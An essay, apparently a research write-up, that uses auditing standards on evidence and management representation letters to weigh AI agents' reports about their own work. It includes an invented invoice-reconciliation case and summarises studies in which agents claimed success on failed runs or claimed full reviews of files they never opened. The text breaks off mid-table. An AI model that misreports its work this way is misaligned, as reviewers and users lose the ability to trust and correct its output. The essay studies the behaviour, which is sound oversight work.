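# Audit evidence rankings as a model for weighing what AI agents say about their own work

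## The shared problem: judging work from the account of whoever did it

In a financial audit, accountants who are independent of a company examine its financial statements. The company's managers prepare the statements, the auditor tests them and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair, and investors, lenders and other outsiders rely on the result. A good part of the published standards that auditors follow deals with the problem that the people who know the company best are also the people whose account the auditor has to check.

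A person who delegates work to an AI agent has much the same problem. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps and then reports on what it did. After the agent has worked for several hours, the person may receive a few paragraphs, all of which the agent wrote.

### How a financial audit works

US federal law has for more than 90 years required companies on the country's stock exchanges to publish audited financial reports, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress set up the PCAOB to oversee those audits and write standards for them. The financial statements in these reports show what a company owns and owes on a given date, and how those amounts changed over a period.

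Under PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the current US standard on an auditor's general duties, management is responsible for preparing the financial statements and the auditor for expressing an opinion on them. Auditors tell readers this in every report. The model audit report in PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* contains the sentence "These financial statements are the responsibility of the Company's management." An auditor who is not satisfied with the statements still leaves corrections to management. SEC's *All About Auditors* (2002), a guide for investors from the US securities regulator, gives the auditor two options, requiring the company to change the statements or declining to issue a standard report.

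All of an auditor's testing is meant to find material misstatements. A misstatement is a difference between what the financial statements report and what the accounting rules require, and it is material if it could plausibly influence the economic decisions of people who use the statements. A company that overstates its sales by a third has made a material misstatement, whether through error or fraud.

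Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC)'s *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the counterpart of AS 1000 in many other countries, explains that auditors cannot be certain because most of the evidence they can get is persuasive but not conclusive. They also examine only some of the evidence, which they tell readers in the model report by saying that they examined it "on a test basis".

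The auditor's opinion matters to outsiders because they cannot inspect the company themselves. The SEC guide describes the public benefit as assurance "beyond managements' own assertions" for investors, banks that may lend to the company, and other businesses that deal with it.

### What an agent does, and what it hands back

An AI agent consists of a language model, which produces text in response to text, and software called a harness, which runs the commands the model writes. When the model writes a command to open a file, for example, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model as further input. This repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another command. That message is the final report, in which the agent says what it did and whether it succeeded.

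The workspace is the files, programs and accounts in other systems that the agent can write to as it works. For the experiments in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) put a collection of documents or code in an isolated computing environment. They gave a commercial coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, a written request to review the collection and let it work alone. They then collected its closing message and any report it had saved. They also recorded every command, result and message in a transcript, so they could compare the agent's account with its actions. Some agents started other agents, called subagents, to do part of the reading, so the closing message described work that the main agent knew about only secondhand.

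An ordinary user may have no such transcript, or no time to read one. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept the agent's work, or a system acting for that person. Checking every step could take the reviewer as much work as doing the task again, which would defeat the purpose of delegating it. But accepting the final report unchecked leaves the agent as the only judge of its own work. Auditors have long had to work between these two extremes, which is why their methods are worth examining.

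The comparison rests on four pairings.

| In a financial audit | In work delegated to an agent | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Agent | Does the work and gives the account of it |
| Company | Workspace | The place where the work happens and where many of its records lie |
| Auditor | Reviewer | Tests the account and decides whether to accept it |
| Investor | Whoever uses the work | Relies on the result without having watched the work |

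Each row is a hypothesis that the following sections test. Some difficulties are already clear. AS 1000 requires the auditor to be independent of the company in both fact and appearance, but the reviewer often wrote the agent's instructions and wants the job finished. The reviewer may also be the person who uses the work, in which case the last two rows merge. Besides its managers, a company has other staff, a bank and customers who keep records, while an agent's workspace may hold very little that the agent did not write or could not have changed.

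Other researchers have already applied parts of audit method to AI. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examines claims that organizations make about the agents they run, such as "a person approves every external email", and bases trust in a record on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Zhao borrows only the structure of an audit, leaving aside materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence. Zhao's cases also concern a firm's claims about its agent, whereas a reviewer reading an agent's final report has to judge the agent's claims about its own work.

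### A running example

A company asks an agent to reconcile 2,000 supplier invoices with purchase orders, which means checking each supplier's bill against the company's own record of what it agreed to buy and at what price. Where the two differ, the agent is to post a correction in the accounting system. When it finishes, the agent reports, "All 2,000 reconciled, 37 mismatches corrected, all checks pass."

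In fact the agent never opened 60 of the invoices, meaning that no line of them ever reached it through any of its tools. Smyth and colleagues used a similar test for whether an agent had touched a file. The company and the invoices are invented, but Smyth and colleagues found real agents that reported complete reviews of files they had only partly opened.

The reviewer does not yet know that the agent left 60 invoices unopened, 3% of the total, and it is hard to say from the outside how much damage they could do. The agent found 37 mismatches in the 1,940 invoices it did open, a rate of about 1.9%. If the unopened invoices resemble the rest, and if the agent missed nothing in the rest, the 60 contain about one more mismatch (60 × 37 ÷ 1,940 ≈ 1.1). But the reviewer has no grounds for assuming that they are similar. The 60 might be poor scans that the agent could not read easily, or they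 might all come from one supplier that has been charging the wrong price since spring.

Six items are available to the reviewer:

1. The final report.
2. A log file that the agent wrote.
3. The output of a check script, a short program that the agent wrote and ran to test its own results.
4. Supplier statements that the agent downloaded and saved. A supplier statement is the supplier's own list of the invoices it has sent to the company and the payments it has received.
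5. The accounting system's posting history, a record that the system keeps of every entry. The agent can make postings but cannot edit this history.
6. Statements that the reviewer requests directly from the suppliers.

The numbers are labels and don't rank the items. The first five items already exist when the agent stops. The sixth will exist only if the reviewer writes to the suppliers and waits for them to answer. The list includes no transcript like the one Smyth and colleagues captured, and the log in item 2 is the agent's own.

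### Assertions, representations and audit evidence

An assertion is a specific claim contained in a statement. A line in a company's accounts that reads "inventory, $2 million" looks like a single claim but holds several: the goods exist, the company owns them, the figure leaves none of them out, and $2 million is the right value. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, sorts the assertions in financial statements into five categories:

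- Existence or occurrence: the assets and debts exist, and the recorded transactions took place.
- Completeness: the statements include everything that belongs in them.
- Valuation or allocation: the amounts are appropriate.
- Rights and obligations: the company holds the rights to its assets, and the debts are its own.
- Presentation and disclosure: the statements classify and describe their contents properly.

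An auditor may divide things up differently, provided that the division still brings out the kinds of misstatement that could occur.

The agent's one-line report can be divided into separate claims in the same way. By writing "All 2,000 reconciled", the agent claims that 2,000 comparisons took place, which is a claim of occurrence. Together with the next few words, it also implies that no mismatch remains beyond the 37, which is a claim of completeness. By writing "37 mismatches corrected", the agent claims that 37 invoices did differ from their orders, that a posting exists for each, and that the amounts in those postings are right. "All checks pass" means only that some checks ran and none failed. The reader has to find out elsewhere which checks ran and how many invoices they covered.

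The claim of occurrence is false because the agent left 60 invoices unopened. Whether the claim of completeness is also false depends on what those invoices contain. A reviewer could disprove the first claim by finding one invoice that the agent skipped, but would have to compare all 60 with their orders to settle the second.

A claim also needs criteria to be judged against. For financial statements, these are the reporting framework, such as US accounting rules, which both sides know in advance. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when someone has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "All 2,000 reconciled" gives only the coverage. It leaves unclear whether an invoice counts as a mismatch if it is one cent above the order, or if it adds a delivery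 charge the order never mentioned. If the original instructions left this open, the reviewer has to decide it before any test of the claim can have a clear result.

A representation is a statement that management makes to the auditor. PCAOB's *Management Representations*, an earlier version of the current US standard, describes managers making many representations during an audit, aloud and in writing, in answer to the auditor's questions and through the financial statements themselves. Some go into a formal letter to the auditor, and the PCAOB's model letter ends with signature lines for the chief executive and the chief financial officer.

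Definitions differ on whether representations include the financial statements themselves. The definition in Flood (2015), in *Wiley Practitioner's Guide to GAAS 2015*, comes from a separate set of US standards. It limits a "written representation" to a statement that confirms certain matters or supports other evidence, and excludes the financial statements and the assertions in them. This narrower usage is more convenient for discussing agents because it separates the work from what the agent says about it. In the running example, the corrected accounts correspond to the financial statements, and the final report corresponds to what the managers tell the auditor about those statements. The report is therefore a representation, and it contains all the assertions picked out above.

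Audit evidence is all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion. Under AS 1105 it includes information that supports management's assertions and information that contradicts them. All six items can therefore count as evidence, including the agent's final report and the log it wrote about itself, just as management's representations do. But an item becomes evidence only when the reviewer uses it, so a posting history that the reviewer never opens plays no part in the decision, and neither does a supplier's statement that nobody requested. How much weight each item deserves is a separate question, for which the standards rank evidence by its source and by how the auditor obtained it.

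## How auditing standards rank evidence

Auditors judge how far to trust a piece of evidence using one of two standards that largely agree. Auditors in the United States use the PCAOB's AS 1105. Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). National regulators publish their own editions, such as IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)* (2023) in Ireland and the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) (ISA (UK)) 500, Audit Evidence* in Britain.

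Both texts contain a short list comparing kinds of evidence, which is usually what people mean by the "hierarchy of evidence" in auditing. The list covers only the quality of evidence, so it has to be read together with the rules on quantity.

### Quantity and quality

In AS 1105 the PCAOB requires "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it for the risk involved. Appropriateness concerns the quality of the evidence, which must be both relevant and reliable. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the assertion the auditor is testing. Its reliability is how far the auditor can trust it, given its source and how the auditor obtained it. A bank's letter about a company's cash balance may be highly reliable, but it doesn't help the auditor decide whether the company owns its warehouse.

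Auditors should obtain more evidence when the risk of a material misstatement is higher, but they need less corroboration when the evidence is of better quality. For example, an auditor who has the bank's own reply about a cash balance needs less additional evidence than one who has only the company's printout.

The PCAOB says that more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". Masomo Msingi, a site with study notes on ISA 500, concludes more bluntly that unreliable evidence is never appropriate, however much of it the auditor gathers.

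Evidence of the same type tends to be wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent marks all 2,000 invoices in its results file as reconciled, including 60 it never opened. If the agent draws its log from that file, the log has 2,000 lines. A check script that counts the lines marked as reconciled finds 2,000 and passes. The reviewer could ask for a longer log or run the script a hundred times and still get the same answer, because both depend on the same file. A reply from one supplier whose invoices the agent skipped would be much less evidence, but it could reveal the error.

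### The comparisons and the reasons for them

The PCAOB gives four comparisons and qualifies each with "in general". ISA 500 gives five, which aCOWtancy's study notes, *The relevance and reliability of audit evidence*, list in short form.

| More reliable | Less reliable | In AS 1105? | In ISA 500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from an independent outside source | Evidence from inside the company | Yes, if the outsider is knowledgeable | Yes |
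| Company information under effective controls | The same information without them | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Original documents | Copies and conversions | Yes | Yes |
| Written evidence | Spoken evidence | No | Yes |

Auditors prefer outside sources because, as Masomo Msingi explains, managers who are manipulating the figures may invent documents to support them. An outsider usually has no reason to help with that, and may have a reason to do the opposite. A company that wants to hide its debts would prefer some invoices to go missing, but its supplier wants to be paid and so has an incentive to list them all. The supplier's list is therefore good evidence of whether the company has left out debts. It is weaker evidence that a disputed bill is correct, because the supplier, though independent of the company,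 still has an interest in being paid.

The PCAOB's wording is narrower than the usual summary of it. It ranks evidence from a "knowledgeable" outside source above evidence that comes *only* from inside the company, so a company record that agrees with an outside record doesn't fall into the weaker category. The PCAOB also requires the auditor to assess how far any restrictions or disclaimers that outsiders attach to their evidence reduce its reliability.

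Information that a company produces is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment can't be the person who entered it. Many controls are built into software. An accounting program may reject an invoice number that it already holds, and may limit who can change past entries. Controls like these make a record more reliable because they constrain everyone who uses the system, whether careless, mistaken or dishonest. They help only if they work, which the auditor can't assume. Under AS 1105, an auditor who uses information the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. The auditor must also decide whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

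The PCAOB applies this comparison to electronic information the company received from outsiders as well as to information it produced itself. Outsiders created the received information, but the company has since held it, which raises separate problems.

Direct evidence ranks above indirect evidence because each person between the event and the auditor may make a mistake, leave something out or change the account. An auditor who watches staff count the stock knows more about the count than one who hears about it from the warehouse manager, though staff may count more carefully when an auditor is watching.

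Tampering leaves fewer traces on a copy than on an original. A photocopy doesn't show that someone scraped off a figure and typed another over it. Under AS 1105, the reliability of photocopies, faxes and documents converted to film or digital form depends on the controls over the conversion. Comparing originals with copies needs some care now that many records start out in electronic form. A ledger entry that began as data has no paper original, and an exact copy of a data file loses nothing. The comparison still matters for a scanned invoice and for text that software extracts from the scan, because the software can misread a 3 as an 8. The agent in the running example works from such text whenever a supplier sends a scan.

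The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. But if there are signs that a document isn't authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling the auditor, the auditor has to change the planned tests or add others, and consider how the problem affects the rest of the audit.

ISA 500 also prefers written evidence to spoken evidence. According to Masomo Msingi, people can withdraw or dispute what they said aloud. Writing records the exact words, and a dated note also shows when someone wrote them. This preference gives little help to a reviewer of an AI agent, since nearly everything an agent produces is in writing. An agent's final report would count as documentary evidence, even though it serves the same purpose as a manager's answer to an auditor's question. Writing is also more reliable only if the text stays unchanged, and a log in the agent's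 workspace may not. The agent can revise the log later or write all of it at the end.

### How separate comparisons became a ladder

Each of these comparisons changes only one feature. AS 1105 does not rank the features against each other, though teaching material often does. PastPaperHero, an exam-preparation site, tells students that the international standards "establish a generally accepted evidence hierarchy" and sets it out as a numbered list. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly from independent outside sources comes first, followed by outside evidence that reaches the auditor through the client.

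Those two places follow from the comparisons, because both kinds of evidence come from outsiders and only one reaches the auditor directly. The order further down is less clear. On OpenTuition, a forum for accountancy students, a student posting as piero980 (2016) asked which of two orderings was right. As the student remembered it, OpenTuition's lectures ranked evidence that the auditor obtains directly above internal evidence under effective controls, while the training company Kaplan's material ranked them the other way round. The comparisons can't settle this, because they come from different lines of the list.

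A ladder of evidence has to settle many comparisons that the auditing standards leave open. Suppose an auditor marks each piece of evidence yes or no on the four features in AS 1105: independent source, effective controls, obtained directly, and original document. There are 16 possible combinations (2⁴), which make 120 pairs. One combination clearly outranks another if it does at least as well on every feature and better on at least one. This is true of 65 pairs (3⁴ − 2⁴). In the other 55, each combination is better on at least one feature, so the auditor needs another basis for choosing. Adding the fifth comparison, from ISA 500, leaves 285 of 496 pairs undecided, which is more than half.

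These counts show that a complete ranking requires weights, which the standards don't supply. Whoever writes the ranking has to choose them, usually without saying so. The ranking is still a fair shortcut where one piece of evidence is better in every respect. The counts don't measure how often auditors meet a conflict, because some combinations hardly ever occur and real features come in degrees.

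### When the comparisons conflict

Suppose a company sells to thousands of small shops, and its billing software blocks any shipment that has no invoice. The auditor has tested the software and it works. The auditor also writes to a shop to ask what it owes, and a temporary employee there replies from memory with a figure that differs from the company's ledger. The shop's answer is independent, written and sent directly to the auditor, while the ledger is internal, but most auditors would still think the ledger more likely to be right. The PCAOB's standard allows for this case because it ranks outside evidence above internal evidence only when the outside source is knowledgeable, but it doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough.

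The preference for direct evidence can also conflict with the preference for expertise. An auditor who looks at a tray of diamonds has direct evidence that the tray contains clear stones, but may be unable to tell diamonds from glass. A gemologist's report is indirect, but much better evidence of what the stones are worth. If the company employs the gemologist, the report is also less independent.

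In AS 1105, the PCAOB's rules on specialists who work for the company come closest to a method for weighing skill against independence. The auditor assesses the specialist's knowledge, skill and ability, and separately assesses how far the company can influence the specialist's judgments, for instance through pay, contracts or family ties. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence about the specialist's work as the specialist's skill falls, as the company's influence rises, or as the work becomes more important to the auditor's conclusion. The PCAOB leaves the auditor to judge how much more is needed and how far skill makes up for a lack of independence.

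The ranking also doesn't determine which piece of evidence is right when two disagree. AS 1105 requires the auditor to do whatever further work will resolve the matter and to consider its effect on other parts of the audit. Suppose a supplier's statement lists an invoice that the company's ledger lacks. An auditor who simply believed the supplier, as the more reliable source, might wrongly conclude that the ledger is in error. If the supplier posted the invoice on the 30th and the company received it on the 2nd, both records could be accurate. Until the auditor finds out, the ranking is only a reason to take the discrepancy seriously.

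### Where the list came from

*The Philosophy of Auditing* (1961), by the accounting scholars Robert Mautz and Hussein Sharaf, was an early attempt to give auditing a theory, and it made evidence one of the field's basic concepts. Statement on Auditing Standards No. 31 (1980), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, contained an early form of today's list. It presumed that evidence was more reliable when it came from independent outside sources, was produced under effective internal control, or rested on the auditor's direct personal knowledge. The Institute said these presumptions were useful only if auditors kept in mind that there were important exceptions. Later standards added the comparisons on original documents and written evidence.

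The PCAOB adopted the Institute's standards when it began work in 2003, and in 2010 it replaced the evidence standard with what is now AS 1105. AS 1105 introduces its comparisons with "in general", which serves much the same purpose as the Institute's warning about exceptions. The standards themselves have therefore never given much support to reading the list as one fixed order.

The IAASB has spent several years revising ISA 500. FRAS Canada's *Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, a project history from Canada's standard-setting bodies, records a discussion in late 2020 about giving auditors a set of attributes for judging information. The IAASB published a draft with that approach in November 2022. In September 2023 the Canadian board was still discussing how auditors would decide which attributes to consider. In December 2024 the IAASB approved a larger project that combined ISA 500 with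 two related standards, and the resulting drafts are the current proposal.

### The August 2026 draft of ISA 500

The IAASB released the new drafts for public comment on August 5 (IAASB, 2026). The Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), which normally adopts the international standards, set out the main changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026).

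ISA 500 requires the auditor to consider the relevance and reliability of information. The draft would require the auditor to evaluate both, considering the source of the information and one or more of five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor would also have to obtain evidence about reliability, by testing the controls over the information or by another procedure. US auditors already have a similar duty for information that the company produces, so the change is larger for auditors who follow the international standard.

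Each attribute corresponds to a different way a record can mislead. The questions below apply the ordinary meaning of the five words to one of the supplier statements the agent downloaded and saved.

| Attribute | A question about the saved statement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the amounts and dates right? |
| Completeness | Does it list every invoice, or did the agent save only the first page? |
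| Authenticity | Did the supplier issue this document, and is the text still the supplier's? |
| Absence of bias | Did the agent save the statements that agreed with its results and leave out the others? |
| Credibility | Does the supplier keep its accounts carefully enough for its word to count? |

The IAASB intends auditors to consider only the attributes that matter for the purpose of the test, and the source of the information affects which ones those are. AUASB (2026), in an agenda paper on the March version of the draft, notes that the source can also affect how extensive the auditor's evaluation must be. The IAASB keeps a specific duty for auditors to consider the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces. The draft would not require auditors to document these judgments in any particular way.

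The attributes improve on the older comparisons in hard cases because an auditor can use them to identify what is wrong with a piece of evidence. The shop's temporary employee is independent but lacks credibility, and the well-controlled ledger is strong on accuracy, though its owner may have an interest in the result. But the draft assigns no weights to the attributes, so an auditor who finds one record stronger on authenticity and another stronger on completeness still has to use judgment.

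The IAASB would also change the definition of audit evidence. Its staff describe an "input-output" model, in which information becomes evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it, including procedures to evaluate its relevance and reliability. A reviewer who reads the invoice agent's log and believes it has used it as evidence under the AS 1105 definition, but under the draft's definition the reviewer would have to test the log first. The stricter definition is probably safer for someone reviewing an agent's report, since an agent can easily produce a long and confident one.

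The proposal is not yet in force, so the five existing comparisons remain the international rule. The IAASB approved the drafts unanimously in June 2026, according to the October update of IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), and IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* sets a comment deadline of December 15, 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), dated March, sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final standards, and the October update does not change it. The new rules would apply to financial periods that begin at least 18 months after the final standards are approved, so auditors would probably not have to use them before 2029. The October update also reports that the IAASB is revising its standard on confirmations from third parties and expects to consult on it from February 2027.

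### Ranking the six items

Auditors measure a source's independence from the company because the company's managers make the claims. In the invoice example, the agent makes the claims, so a reviewer applying the comparisons should measure independence from the agent instead. The company's accounting system is an inside source for an auditor, but it may be an outside source for this reviewer if the agent can't change its records.

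| Place | Item | Who wrote it | Could the agent have changed it? | How the reviewer gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statements requested from suppliers (item 6) | The suppliers | No | Directly from the suppliers |
| 2 or 3 | Posting history (item 5) | The accounting system, from entries that the agent made | No | Directly, by opening the system |
| 2 or 3 | Supplier statements the agent saved (item 4) | The suppliers | Yes | Through the agent |
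| 4 | Output of the check script (item 3) | A program that the agent wrote | Yes | Through the agent |
| 5 | Log file (item 2) | The agent | Yes | Through the agent |
| 6 | Final report (item 1) | The agent | Yes | From the agent |

Statements that the reviewer requests from the suppliers probably rank highest, because they do best on every comparison as long as the person who answers knows the account. They would still leave part of the job untested, because a supplier's list of invoices and payments doesn't include the prices in the company's purchase orders.

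The order of the bottom three items is less certain. The agent wrote all three, could have changed them, and hands them over itself, so the standards' comparisons barely separate them. The script's output ranks fourth because a program that actually ran puts some limit on what its output can be, although the agent chose what the program would test. The log ranks above the final report because it is more detailed and the agent may have written parts of it during the work, but a reviewer could reverse the two with little loss.

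The two items in the middle are hard to place, for different reasons. The supplier statements that the agent saved rank above the posting history for independence, because they have an independent author. But they are copies that have passed through the workspace. If the agent left the files alone, they are nearly as good as statements received directly from the supplier. If it dropped a page or changed a figure, they may be more dangerous than the agent's own log, because the reviewer sees the supplier's name at the top and checks less carefully. They also rank below the log when originals are compared with copies, since the log is an original, though only of the agent's own account.

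The posting history is hard to rank because its reliability depends on the claim it is used to support. The agent can't edit it, and the reviewer can open it without the agent's help, so if the system's controls work, it is about as strong as evidence gets that the agent posted 37 corrections. But it is little better than the agent's word as evidence that the amounts are right, because the agent supplied every amount, and preventing later edits doesn't fix an amount that was wrong when entered.

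## Management's representations and the agent's final report

The agent's final report ranked last of the six items in the invoice example. A statement by managers about their own company's accounts is weak evidence for the same reasons, but auditors must get one in writing before they finish an audit. Auditing standards explain the purpose and limits of these statements, and most of that explanation also applies to an agent's final report.

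### The representation letter

Auditors call the document containing management's written representations a representation letter. The US rules are in the PCAOB's *AU Section 333*, which the PCAOB later renumbered AS 2805. The international rules are in ISA 580, and the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009) is an edition of that standard.

Under the US rules, managers acknowledge that they are responsible for the financial statements and state that they believe the statements are fair. They state that they have given the auditor all financial records and minutes of directors' meetings, and that no transactions are missing from the books. They disclose any fraud they know of or suspect that involves management or important staff. If the auditor found errors that the company didn't correct, managers state that these are immaterial and attach a list. The auditor can ask for further statements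 that suit the company's business.

In the core of the international representation letter, managers state that they have met their responsibility for preparing the financial statements, that they have given the auditor all relevant information and access, and that the accounts include every transaction. Other international standards add subjects such as fraud and lawsuits.

The people with overall responsibility for the company's finances and operations, normally the chief executive and the chief financial officer, sign the representation letter. The auditor must believe that they know about the matters in the letter, either directly or through others. ISA 580 lets them write that their statements are true to the best of their knowledge and belief, and the auditor may ask them to confirm that they first questioned the right staff. A chief executive who joined partway through the year must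 still sign for the whole year. The signers date the letter as close as possible to the date of the auditor's report, and never after it, so that it covers events up to the end of the audit.

Managers can also write exceptions into the letter. In one example from ISA 580, a company has given the auditor all the relevant information except records destroyed in a fire. The managers have still provided the letter, but the auditor has to consider how much the missing records matter.

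### Why auditors need the letter and can't rely on it

Some facts are known only to managers. Suppose a company plans to close one of its divisions, which would reduce the value of the division's equipment. An auditor can look for board minutes or letters to staff, but if the plan is only an intention, there may be little to find. The PCAOB gives a similar example, in which the auditor obtains a written statement of what managers intend because other tests can't establish it. Similarly, under ISA 580, an auditor can't conclude that managers have handed over everything relevant without asking them whether they have.

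The letter also reduces misunderstandings about what managers said earlier in the audit. According to ISA 580, a request for a written answer may prompt managers to think harder than a spoken question would. If they refuse to sign a sentence or reword it, the auditor knows to look into that subject.

ISA 580 states that managers' written representations "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own" about anything they cover. The Irish regulator, IAASA, kept this rule in *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022). Even reliable representations don't reduce the other testing required. If the company prevents the auditor from carrying out a necessary test on a material matter, the managers' written assurance can't replace that test. Under the US rules, the auditor must then either qualify the opinion, approving the financial statements except for a stated matter, or disclaim one, declining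 to give an opinion.

AS 1105 has a similar rule for inquiry, which means asking people questions, whether formally in writing or in casual conversation. The PCAOB warns in a note that questioning company personnel doesn't by itself give the auditor enough evidence about an assertion, or about whether a control works. ISA 580 puts written representations in the same class as answers to inquiries, so signing an answer doesn't make it sufficient. A reviewer who asks an agent "Did you really check all 2,000?" is making an inquiry, so a second "yes" from the same agent isn't enough evidence by itself.

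### When other evidence contradicts the letter, or managers refuse to sign

If other evidence contradicts a representation, the auditor must investigate. Under the US rules, the auditor must also reconsider whether it is reasonable to rely on the managers' other representations. ISA 580 goes further when the auditor can't resolve the contradiction, requiring the auditor to reassess the managers' competence, integrity and diligence and decide how the result affects all the audit evidence, including records that never seemed doubtful.

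A refusal to provide the letter is more serious. Under PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment*, the 2017 text of this rule, the auditor can't give a clean opinion and should ordinarily disclaim an opinion or withdraw from the audit. A qualified opinion may be enough, depending on what the managers wouldn't confirm and why. ICAEW's *Written representations in an ISA audit*, guidance from an English accountancy body, lists the steps under international standards, which are to discuss the refusal with the managers, re-evaluate their integrity, and work out the effect on the opinion. ISA 580 requires a disclaimer if managers won't provide the core statements about their responsibilities, or if the auditor doubts their integrity too much to believe those statements.

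The rule about contradictions is probably the most useful one for a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer picks an invoice and finds that the agent never opened it. An auditor would see this as a reason to doubt "37 mismatches corrected" and "all checks pass" too, since they come from the same report, rather than have the agent process that one invoice and accept the rest.

### What a final report can do for the reviewer

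A final report has three legitimate uses. First, it commits the agent to specifics that someone can check. A reviewer can compare "37 mismatches corrected" with the number of postings in the accounting system's history, but can test little in "Reconciliation complete". Second, it can direct the reviewer to the relevant records, for instance by listing the invoice numbers behind the 37 corrections. Third, it can disclose failures and doubts that would take a reviewer hours to find, such as 60 scans the agent could not read.

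The reviewer can ask for a report that does all of this, and can use the contents of a representation letter to decide what to request for the invoice job.

| Managers state in the letter | The agent could state in its report |
|---|---|
| They prepared the financial statements under the accounting rules | Which differences it treated as mismatches, and which it ignored |
| They gave the auditor all relevant records | Where it saved every file, log and script that it made |
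| The accounts include every transaction | How many invoices it opened, with a list of those it didn't |
| The attached list shows every uncorrected error | Which mismatches it found and left alone, and why |
| They have disclosed events after the end of the year | Which invoices or orders changed while it was working |

None of these statements would be proof on its own. If the agent lists 1,940 invoices as opened, the reviewer still needs another record to establish that it opened them. But a reviewer can disprove a specific list much more easily than a general assurance. A missing or evasive answer is also a warning, as it is when managers reword a sentence in their representation letter.

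Managers face legal penalties for signing a false representation letter, but an agent faces none for a false report. Whether its report deserves even limited trust therefore depends on how often such reports are false.

### Claims of success that the outcome contradicts

Researchers have measured false reports in several ways, and the rates they find depend heavily on what they count. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims of success with the results in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline, shop or phone company. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program decides whether each run succeeded by comparing the final state of the simulated company's systems with the correct one, so the agent's words don't affect the verdict.

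The agents failed 1,730 runs. In 616 of them (36%) the agent claimed success in its closing message, and in 753 (44%) it admitted that it couldn't do the job, handed the customer to a human or stopped to ask before acting. The other 361 closing messages were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by searching for typical phrases, and the results matched a manual check of 200 messages 91.5% of the time. The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it used the reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

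These percentages are shares of failures, but a reviewer reading a claim of success doesn't know whether the run failed. Only 6% of all runs were false successes. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false (616 ÷ 8,762). How much weight a report deserves therefore depends on how often the agent fails as well as on how often it reports a failure as a success.

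Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, and a program tests whether the apps are in the right state. Among 1,879 failed runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, the agents recorded success in 1,425 (76%). Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success, and runs in which the agent recorded nothing. The models are also a few years old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

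Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give the best figure for real work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports that coding agents gave to developers in recorded conversations. One researcher compared each report with the agent's earlier actions and their results, and another verified the judgment. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. A report with nine true claims and one exaggeration counts as unfaithful on this measure, so 37% is not the share of jobs that failed.

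In one of the conversations, a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and told the user that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. Each block of instructions began with a comment, and the new code skipped any block that did, so it ran none of them. The agent had edited the files as it said, but it hadn't established that the edit worked. Yang and colleagues found that 69% of claims overstated success in a similar way in a separate set of 339, drawn from cases in which agents backed down after a user challenged them.

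### Checks never run, and omissions

An agent can also report a check it never did. Smyth and colleagues measured this with five review tasks: planning work from a software team's backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, and examining code for security problems, for faults in a server configuration and for readiness to release. They ran each of 12 models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. The files in each task were together short enough for the models to take in at once, so agents didn't skip files for lack of room.

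A file counted as touched if the recorded tool output contained at least one line unique to that file. Even so, agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each final message and saved report alongside the list of skipped files and classified what the agent had told the user.

| Model | Runs | Runs with a skipped file | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
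|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
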